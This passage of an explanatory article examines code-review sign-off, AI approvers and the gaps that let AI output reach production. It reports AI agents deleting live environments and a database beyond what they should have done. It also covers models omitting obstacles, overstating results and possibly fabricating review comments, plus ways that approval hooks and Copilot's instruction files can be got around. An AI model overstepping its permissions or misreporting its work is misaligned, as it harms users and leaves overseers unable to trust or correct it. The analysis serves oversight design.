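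Those numbers are invented, and *c* might not fall that far. But Dratsch and colleagues thought ten correct suggestions in a row were enough to establish credibility, and a good coding agent will produce far longer runs.

The formula also counts every fault equally. A reviewer who catches nine misspelled labels and misses one double charge has a catch rate of 90%, but the shop would still have to refund the customers it overcharged. It therefore makes sense to calculate a separate escape rate for serious faults.

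### Measuring the catch rate

Few teams know their own *c*, because the errors that reviewers miss stay hidden until something breaks. The most direct way to measure it is to plant faults and count how many the reviewers report, as Biro and colleagues did. A team would have to do this on a copy of the code or reliably stop the planted faults from being released.

The estimate will be rough unless the team plants many faults. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones an agent makes. Reviewers who know about the test will probably read more carefully for a while, which is good for the code but makes the measurement less reliable.

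Another method uses two reviewers who check the same work independently. Suppose Ana finds 12 faults, Ben finds 10, and 6 of the faults are on both lists. Ana found 6 of Ben's 10, so her catch rate is probably about 60%. If she found 12 faults at that rate, there should be about 20 in total. Together they found 16 different faults, which leaves about 4 that neither noticed.

This works only if the two reviewers miss faults independently, and with AI output they often won't, because a convincing mistake is likely to fool both. Their lists then overlap more than the method assumes, so it overstates how well they did. A fault that fools everyone doesn't affect the estimate at all. The estimate of four remaining faults is therefore best read as a minimum.

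### The reviewer's time budget

The calculation for the website's two editors also applies to code. A reviewer who has *H* hours a week for *N* changes, each needing *m* hours, can properly review a share *r* = *H* ÷ (*N* × *m*) of them, up to 100%. The rest go unread unless the reviewer hurries through everything.

AI has raised *N* much faster than anyone has raised *H*. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites the stock-market prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as reporting that each of its engineers now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If colleagues still read all of each other's code, each has to read more than 45 times as much as before. Hiring more engineers doesn't solve this, because each new engineer also adds code to review.

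The number needs careful interpretation. Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, and a single generated file can add thousands of lines that nobody needs to read closely. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, reported a much lower figure four months earlier, with engineers shipping eight times more code per quarter. The two measures may not be comparable, so both are worth trying.

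A hypothetical reviewer has ten hours a week for reviews and needs half an hour per change. In 2024 the reviewer received 20 changes a week, which took exactly ten hours. This example assumes that 10% of changes are faulty, that a proper review catches 60% of faults, and that the number of changes has grown as fast as the amount of code.

| Growth since 2024 | Changes a week | Time available for each | Share properly reviewed at 30 minutes each | Faulty changes signed off a week, if the rest go through unread |
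|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 minutes | 100% | 0.8 |
| 8-fold | 160 | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 12.5% | 14.8 |
| 45-fold | 900 | 40 seconds | 2.2% | 88.8 |

This isn't an estimate for Anthropic, where engineers may rely on automated tests and AI reviewers for much of the checking, and changes may have become larger rather than more numerous. Larger changes wouldn't help the reviewer much, since they take longer to read. In the last row, the reviewer is as skilled and conscientious as before but signs off more than a hundred times as many faulty changes, because nearly all the extra changes go in without a proper review.

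The best objection to this arithmetic is that engineers who no longer write code by hand have more time to review it. A reviewer who spent 35 hours a week on reviews instead of ten could review 70 changes. That is nearly half of the changes in the 8-fold case, but less than 8% in the 45-fold case. Reviewing for that long would also be tedious, and the reviewer's attention would probably suffer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Growing use of the tools and changes in how people reviewed code eventually put the target within reach. The study concludes that human attention and judgement are now the bottleneck. It covers only one company, but even doubling output put pressure on review there.

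## How does AI output reach production without a valid sign-off?

Some AI output takes effect without review, or is reviewed by someone who doesn't know that an AI produced part of it. Two episodes at Amazon, which press coverage often treats as one, and a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government show several ways this can happen. Amazon disputes important parts of what newspapers reported, so its two episodes are better evidence of how gaps can arise than of exactly what happened.

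### Amazon's cost tool, December 2025

Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, the tool had an interruption in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon and its critics agree that this happened and that an engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent.

The *Financial Times* first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", the live set-up the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same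 permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It stressed that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

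These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A role with too many permissions would explain how an agent could act without a second approval. Amazon is also right that an engineer with the same role could have caused the same damage by hand. But an engineer who hands the problem to an agent, instead of typing the delete command themselves, may learn of the deletion only afterwards.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. It's still unclear whether Kiro asked for authorisation and the engineer approved, perhaps without a review, or whether somebody had turned off the authorisation request, in which case there was no approval.

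The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer under the new rule, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague has to approve only the engineer's access to production, and not each change, the agent could then make any change without review.

The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving an AI tool called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that this event affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told the technology news site GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. Amazon therefore disputes where the second event took place, but not that it happened.

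### Amazon's shop, March 2026

The March outages hit Amazon's retail website and app, not AWS. On 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Managers discussed this and other recent outages at a weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting based on internal emails and briefings. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, reportedly planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

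Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents complicate this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. They may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistaken one.

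Amazon apparently did tighten its rules in another way. NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, relays a *Business Insider* report on a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the retail business's most critical systems. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing these systems, and had to use an internal documentation and approval tool.

The reset and Amazon's denial are compatible if the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not an AI had helped. Reports of the denial differ. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says Amazon denied that senior engineers must sign off *every* AI-assisted change, which would leave room for a narrower rule. Rogelberg reports an unqualified denial. Treadwell may have proposed the rule and dropped it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email.

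The reported losses suggest that a rule aimed at AI would have missed the bigger problem. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed incorrect delivery times at checkout, and the company lost 120,000 orders. NDTV reports that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible, so this may be the incident with the wiki. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, more than 50 times as many. According to the internal documents, that outage followed a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. None of the reports connects that change to AI.

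Senior sign-off of AI-written code might not have prevented the smaller outage either, because by Amazon's account there was no AI-written code to sign off.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. Deloitte produced a short Statement of Assurance, dated 18 June 2025, and a long Final Report, dated 4 July.

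On 22 August, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent DEWR a list of suspicious references. Lisa Burton Crawford, the supposed author of two of the cited books, confirmed that they don't exist. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a judge in a court case on welfare debts. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, but the orders don't contain the quotation and have no paragraph 25.

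Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. Its team had used a ChatGPT-based tool to help analyse the system's code, with DEWR's consent and after a risk assessment. Just before delivery, it had also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house AI tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. The false references came from this last step, which probably looked too clerical to need a risk assessment.

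| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | The journalist's first questions reach DEWR and Deloitte |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance about both uses of AI and states that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors |
| 8 September | DEWR denies this and asks for A$97,587.11 back |
| 26 September | Deloitte delivers corrected versions |
| 14 October | Deloitte's chief executive apologises |

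DEWR (2025) wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised straight away for "poorly transcribed" references but had never attributed them to AI. It added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte refunded a little over a fifth of the contract's original value.

Even the correction disclosed only part of what happened. In the letter with the new versions, Deloitte listed an addition to the methodology about the agreed use of AI on the code, but nothing about the citations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) web page describes the update as a "small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and doesn't mention AI.

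It isn't publicly known who approved the original report. The government blacked out the Deloitte partners' names before releasing the letters, which don't state who cleared the report for delivery. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. But in the October apology, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if a team member checked the footnotes but no more senior review took place. Whoever gave the final approval may not have known that an AI had completed the citations.

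Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) at least contains something close to an attestation. On page 2, the firm wrote, "We believe that the statements made in this report are accurate". It disclaimed any warranty for information that DEWR had supplied, but the literature review was its own work. A footnote on page 4 cites one of the nonexistent books.

DEWR had a chance to catch the problem too. On 1 July, three days before delivery, its staff emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting issues in the Final Report's footnotes and references. Emails released by DEWR show that nine of them were about broken links. Somebody had evidently clicked on the links, but doing so would not expose an invented book cited without a link.

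Somebody checked the references one by one only after the scandal. The table from that check, which DEWR also released, marks 13 of the 45 entries for the Statement of Assurance as needing review. Some of these had only a wrong date or a misspelt name. The check was imperfect, since it accepted two citations that place the same article in different journals.

### Five gaps and what it costs to close them

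Output can reach production without a valid sign-off when an approval still counts after the work has changed, as with the payment service. These cases and GitHub's rules for administrators suggest five other ways.

| Gap | Example | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route into production requires no sign-off | Amazon's cost tool, as reported | Require approval at the production system itself | Slower changes, including urgent ones |
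| The agent inherits its operator's permissions | Amazon's cost tool, as reported | Give the agent its own, narrower permissions | More interruptions, and a list of permissions to maintain |
| The signer doesn't know that AI was involved | Possibly Deloitte's report | Disclose AI use, and run checks that work without disclosure | Staff time for every item checked |
| AI advice never goes through review | The outdated wiki at Amazon | Review the action that follows from the advice | Reviews of manual work, and upkeep of internal documents |
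| An administrator merges without approval | GitHub's rules for administrators | Limit overrides, and review the code afterwards | Some urgent fixes have to wait |

An engineer with the right role can often change a live service directly by typing a command, without opening a pull request, so an approval rule that covers only pull requests doesn't apply. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all. The safest place for the approval check is the production system, because every change has to reach it, however the change is made.

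The extra review time depends on how many changes the rule covers. Suppose each of Amazon's 335 critical systems gets ten changes a week, and a second reviewer spends half an hour on each change. (The ten changes and the half hour are invented.) That adds 1,675 hours of review a week, which is full-time work for about 45 people. A service may also fail at night, when the second reviewer is asleep. An organisation could let one engineer act alone in an emergency, as long as the record shows that the change is unsigned and a colleague reviews it the next day.

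**Inherited permissions.** An agent with too much access also caused damage outside Amazon. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live system as safe to delete and erased it, along with a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and later admitted that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

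Separating those two steps would help. The agent could be allowed to read the live system and propose a plan, which a person would read and then carry out. This is slower, which is why some programmers let their agents act without asking. People may also start to approve requests automatically if they get too many. It makes more sense to let the agent do harmless things without asking, but not let it delete anything.

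**Undisclosed AI use.** Deloitte had a disclosure policy, and according to its letter, everyone on the team had been trained on the importance of checking AI output against source materials, but neither was enough to prevent undisclosed AI use. A disclosure rule is still worth having, but it works only if people remember that it applies even when they use AI for a quick formatting job.

Checking the things an AI is likely to get wrong is more reliable, whether or not anyone has admitted to using one. In a report like Deloitte's, that means opening every source. At a guess of five minutes each, the 45 entries in the Statement of Assurance would take just under four hours, and the Final Report's footnotes, of which there were at least 138, would take another eleven and a half. Two days of a junior consultant's time would have been much cheaper than the refund. Court filings drafted with AI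 need the same kind of check.

**Unreviewed advice** is probably the hardest gap to close. When an engineer asks an AI tool a question and acts on the answer, there may be no AI-written code to label and no file in which a colleague could spot a mistake.

The action can still go through approval, and the engineer can tell the reviewer where the idea came from, but this only helps if the reviewer checks more than the AI's answer. A reviewer who asks the same tool the same question may get the same advice from the same outdated wiki page. AI tools should therefore show which page an answer relies on and when that page was last updated. Someone also has to delete or correct old pages, which few teams budget for.

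Amazon admitted in its statement that its systems had let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". This suggests another remedy, which is to release changes to a small share of customers first. Doing so would limit the damage from bad advice and from most other mistakes, but every release would take longer.

**Administrators' overrides.** According to GitHub, the owners and administrators of a repository can merge a pull request that has no approving review. This is useful when the only qualified reviewer has left the company or a project has only one developer. But it means the claim that two people approve every change may be true only for changes made by people who aren't administrators. An agent that works through an administrator's account may inherit the override.

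Overrides are difficult to abolish completely because somebody has to be able to change the rules. A company can limit the number of administrators, give them separate accounts for everyday work, and alert a second person whenever anyone uses an override. The review afterwards should cover the code as well as the reason for skipping approval.

### Approval rules that engineers can't switch off

*Business Insider* reported that Amazon already had a formal approval process on 5 March, and somebody deployed a change without following it. A written rule is easy to skip under pressure, so some companies use software to enforce it.

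Anthropic's guidance on Claude Code describes one way to do this. A *hook* is a script that runs automatically before the agent acts. It can allow the action, ask the person running the session, or block it. In Anthropic's example, an insurance company uses the agent to release new versions of its customer portal. Releases to the developers' own test system need no approval. Releases to staging, a rehearsal copy of the portal, usually need a yes from the person running the session. Releases to production work like this:

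1. The agent asks to release a particular version and gives the number of a change ticket, the company's record of a requested change.
2. The hook looks up the ticket in the company's own records.
3. It checks that the release manager has approved the ticket, and that the approval is for exactly this version.
4. If both are true, the release goes ahead. Otherwise the hook blocks it and tells the agent how to get approval, so that the agent can pass this on.

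If the script crashes or takes too long, the hook blocks the release.

An engineer can turn off a hook that is in the project's own settings. Anthropic therefore recommends putting essential hooks in *managed settings*, which the company's IT administrators control and which take priority over anything an engineer chooses. The administrators can still override the hooks, but they are a smaller group and are under less pressure to ship a particular feature.

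Anthropic acknowledges several limits. An engineer who changes the script's environment may still be able to change its result, and managed settings are easier to get around on a computer that the company doesn't manage. The arrangement also fails if the agent can edit the approval records. Most importantly, a hook restricts only the agent, so an engineer can still type commands by hand. Anthropic advises having the production server check the ticket as well, which would cover both.

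A hook also covers only the actions someone thought to list. The example hook checks releases, so it wouldn't run if an agent tried to delete the live environment with another command. Preventing a repeat of the reported Kiro incident would take a separate rule for deletions.

These rules can delay legitimate work, or block it if they are strict. Anthropic suggests measuring how long people wait at each approval step and warns that every restriction takes away something the agent could otherwise do. The example script can't start on most Windows computers, so every release from those computers would fail until somebody adapted the script. Records can also be incomplete, because versions of Claude Code from before mid-November 2026 don't always log a refusal by a managed hook.

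If senior engineers were the required approvers, much of the extra work would fall on them, and many already spend a lot of time fixing AI output. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

A hook can't make the release manager read the code. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". A company would therefore do better to reserve these rules for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, charging customers or changing who has access, so that approvers have time to check each one.

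## Can an AI give the sign-off?

Requiring human approval only for a few dangerous actions leaves open who approves everything else. On GitHub, Copilot has been able to approve pull requests since 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number required to merge a pull request. Until then, its reviews were only advisory, and Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* told developers to rely on people for the final sign-off.

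The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this does not count towards approval until an administrator turns approvals on. A company can block the feature everywhere or let its organisations decide, and they can pass the decision to the people who run each repository. Those people can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, for example to accept them for documentation but not for the payment service.

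If someone pushes a new commit after Copilot has approved a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval. This seems to be automatic for Copilot, while for human reviewers it is an optional setting. But a team can have Copilot review every new push, and GitHub says a review usually takes under 30 seconds, so Copilot could approve the new revision before anyone noticed that the code had changed.

### Can Copilot approve its own code?

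An AI can apparently give the sign-off. Copilot reviews pull requests from its own coding agent, and GitHub's guide to these reviews contains no rule against Copilot approving those pull requests. The guide also describes a "Fix with Copilot" button, which sends a review comment to the coding agent and can add the agent's fix to the same pull request. Copilot could therefore find a fault, fix it and approve the fix.

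GitHub's rule that people can't approve changes they asked Copilot to make doesn't close this gap, because the requester no longer needs to approve anything. In a repository that requires one approval, a developer could request a change, get Copilot's approval and merge the code unread. Requiring two approvals would mean a second person had to approve the change, since the requester's own approval still wouldn't count.

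Another weakness is that whoever writes a change, including a coding agent, can also rewrite the instructions for its review. Teams can give Copilot written guidance on what to check, and Copilot reads it from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions before merging them. A sensible precaution is to exclude the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

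Under SLSA, Copilot's approval would not count towards two-party review, because both parties must be "trusted persons", which the specification defines as humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The exception for a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot covers only the robot's own contributions, so it doesn't allow the robot to review other people's work.

The definition of a trusted robot probably explains why automation can be trusted to write unreviewed code but not to approve code. A trusted robot acts only in "explicitly defined contexts", and no single person can influence its code. People can vet such a program once, as Meta does with its fixed scripts. A coding agent does whatever the next developer asks, so vetting it once isn't enough. A reviewer that takes instructions from the branch under review also seems to conflict with the requirement that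 no single person can influence the robot's code.

### The case for letting it approve

The main argument for letting an AI sign off is the volume of code to review. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor coding agent. The number of lines added rose by 281% in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. They also cite data on more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91%.

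AI reviews are fast and cheap by comparison. In Shen and colleagues' own experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 at its default effort took a median of 39 seconds to review each change, typically ran two sets of tests in that time, and cost about nine cents per change. The hypothetical reviewer with 900 changes a week had 40 seconds for each. Opus could review all 900 for about $85.

AI reviewers may also be more consistent than tired people. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews, none of the verdicts changed, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%. But a consistent reviewer that accepts a faulty change will probably accept it again, so repeating the review is unlikely to catch the fault.

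Some organisations already ship code that no person has read. Meta's RADAR system limits the risk by letting only low-risk changes skip human review. Tau Ceti, a project to build a library of machine-checked mathematics, relies instead on a program that checks every proof. According to Lean, people set the project's direction through roadmaps, while AI contributors write and review the code.

An AI can't lose a licence, repay a client or explain itself to a regulator, so the usual objection is that it can't answer for a mistake. Most of the rules for signers described earlier require a human for that reason. But the administrator who turned on Copilot's approvals and chose the file paths can attest that Copilot's review is good enough for those files, and the organisation can hold the administrator accountable for that attestation. The human then signs off on the rule that lets Copilot approve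 changes to those files, instead of on each change.

Letting Copilot approve changes seems defensible if the administrator has evidence that it catches faults. Copilot's assessments appear even when its approvals are off, so a team can plant faults in test changes and count how many it would have approved. Even if Copilot rejected all 30 planted faults, its true miss rate could be nearly 10%.

### How well AI reviewers do

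Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on the kind of mistake that such a gate is meant to catch. They took 90 changes that coding agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set. Three Claude models reviewed every change at three levels of effort. They could read and run the code but had no access to the stricter tests, the official fix or the internet.

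| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct changes rejected, out of 35 (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

Every reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Suppose 167 of every 1,000 incoming changes are wrong, roughly the share Shen and colleagues counted among Django changes that pass the standard tests. Opus at medium effort would accept about 79 of them and reject about 48 good ones. Halving the number of faults is well worth nine cents a change, but about one in 11 accepted changes would still be faulty.

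The effort setting matters for Copilot too. A developer requesting a review can choose "Lite" or the more thorough "Balanced", and GitHub's guide doesn't limit approvals to Balanced reviews. Copilot's settings differ from Claude's, so Claude's percentages don't apply to it, but it would still be unwise to let developers choose the lightest review for their own work.

There is serious doubt about whether all 55 changes counted as wrong really were. The strict tests come from the official fix and may require things that the original problem report never mentioned. A Claude model later judged that this was true of 32 of the 55. It found only six where the report clearly required the tested behaviour, and Opus accepted one of those at medium or high effort. Six cases are too few to establish a miss rate, but 45% may well be too high.

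In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong, so a team that looked only at the verdict would miss the warning. The reviewer may have decided that the defect was outside the scope of the request, and sometimes that may have been right.

Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that runs an AI review before every push, and Zhang is a member of the same organisation. Wang declares no competing interest. People who build such a gate have a reason to make it look effective, but the main result does not do so. The label corrections deserve more suspicion. After collecting the reviews, the team changed 11 of the 90 labels, which lowered the share of wrong changes that Opus accepted at medium effort from 55% to 47%. They rechecked every label against written rules and published both sets of results. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the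 models under test, also wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper.

No people reviewed the same 90 changes, so the experiment can't show whether a colleague would have done better. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) does compare AI and human reviewers, but by merge rate, using GitHub pull requests whose reviewers had commented without formally approving or rejecting anything. Developers merged 68.4% of the 1,176 pull requests where only people had commented and 45.2% of the 281 where only AI review agents had.

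Chowdhury and colleagues more or less conclude that the AI reviews were worse, but their study is better evidence that AI reviewers make many unimportant comments than that they miss faults. They examined 98 of the AI-reviewed pull requests that developers had closed without merging. Judging mainly by keywords, they found that in 60.2% of these, fewer than a third of the comments raised anything important. But they didn't run the same analysis on the successful pull requests. The pull requests reviewed by people and by AI may also not be comparable, because a person who comments has already decided that a pull request deserves some time, whereas an AI agent comments on whatever arrives, including changes that nobody wanted. The merge rate also doesn't show whether the merged code was any good.

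### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one AI reviewer misses half the faults, a team might add another and hope to miss only a quarter. That works only if the two miss different faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

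share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is what two independent reviewers would miss. The second is the penalty for making the same mistakes. For 100 faulty changes and two reviewers who each miss 40 of them, the results are:

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 | 24 |
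| 0.3 | 23 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 40 | 0 |

Real pairs of AI reviewers are not independent. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their decisions had been independent, they would have both accepted about 13 of the same changes, but they both accepted 21, a correlation of about 0.57. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's would have caught only five more wrong changes. Part of the overlap may come from the disputed labels, since two good reviewers should both accept a change that isn't actually wrong.

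Those two models come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, which suggests using another developer's model for the second review. It also reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models, so as models improve, they share more of their remaining mistakes.

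In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested a reviewer from another company. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 items (code, tutorials and scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors between them, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses works out at about 0.31.

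The advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. On 29 of the 30 pieces, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Song also used a program to match comments to errors, and the headline result came from one of the pairings that happened to score higher.

Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical about mixing developers. They had 15 openly available models judge whether simple claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. This is because correlation is only one of the formula's two terms, and a more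 diverse partner that is less accurate increases the first term. They also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about two votes' worth of independent information.

Self-review can still catch errors, though. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to two agents, then had an agent read each solution, without running it, and either keep or rewrite it. Codex, using GPT-5.5, failed 33 problems. When it reviewed its own solutions, it fixed 21 of those failures and broke six working solutions. Claude Opus 4.7, reviewing the same solutions, fixed 26 and broke five. Claude's own solutions failed on only ten problems. Each reviewer fixed three of those, but Claude broke three working solutions and Codex broke 13.

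So a weaker reviewer can do harm if it's allowed to edit, and the reviewer's skill seems to matter at least as much as its independence. Having Claude write everything would have been simpler in this experiment. Its unreviewed solutions passed more often than Codex's did after Claude had reviewed them (91.4% against 89.7%), at about half the cost.

None of these studies paired an AI with a person. A human reviewer probably misses different things from an AI, especially if the reviewer knows the business and remembers that the shop's processor identifies payments by their key. A reviewer who reads Copilot's favourable assessment first can easily lose that independence, because they have already been given an answer, like the radiologists who saw a suggested rating. It therefore makes sense to hide the assessment until the reviewer has finished.

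Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy way to catch some errors without knowing the right answer. The reviewer is asked to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite. For the payment service, these could be "every retry uses the same key" and "some retries use a new key". A reviewer that agrees with both must be wrong about one. This check doesn't catch a reviewer whose wrong answers are consistent with each other, and it reveals least about the models that contradict themselves least.

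### Is an AI's account of its own work evidence?

An agent usually finishes with a summary of what it changed, what it tested and whether everything passed. Busy signers want to rely on this summary, and the Linux kernel's rule that an assistant must state what it could not do depends on the summary being honest.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They otherwise behaved about as well as the older model or better, and extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. A signer can't tell from a model's summary alone whether the job went smoothly or the model left out an obstacle.

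Agents also exaggerate their results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI could see this because it had measured the gain itself, but a manager who had only the write-up would have no way to tell.

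Song's study contains a smaller, perhaps more typical example from office life. An AI agent had run the 360 reviews by Claude and copied the results into files without keeping the original output. When Song audited the records, 92% of the comments in one batch of reviews appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Nobody could tell whether the agent had pasted genuine comments into the script or made them up, so Song threw the batch out and described the other Claude records as unverified.

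An agent's summary is therefore a claim, and a useful guide to what needs checking. It becomes evidence when somebody else can confirm it, for example by rerunning the tests on a system the agent can't alter. AI reviewers can be good at supplying evidence that others can check. Of the 232 reviews in which the Claude models rejected a Django change, 216 included a specific input that failed or a command with its result. A developer can rerun that in a minute without trusting the reviewer. Approvals are harder to confirm, because no single input can show that a change has no faults.

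### Formal proof

In mathematics, a program can sometimes demonstrate that a proof is correct. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write such proofs in a language like Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. It doesn't matter whether the author is a professor or an AI, or is trying to cheat.

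On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI, Claude, had written it as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second would take more than two years of full-time work. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day.

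The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is an unusually good attestation. It identifies the work, the requirement and the evidence, and it takes four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
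2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only the statement.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Machines did nearly all the work for the last three, but the first still needed people, because a program can't tell whether a formula means what mathematicians intend. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already given a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. The statement is only a few lines long, although a reader also has to check the definitions it uses.

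People also had to decide which axioms, or statements accepted without proof, the proof could use. Any theorem is easy to prove if the author may add it as an axiom, so one of the comparison tools takes a list of permitted axioms along with the theorem's name, according to its instructions on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

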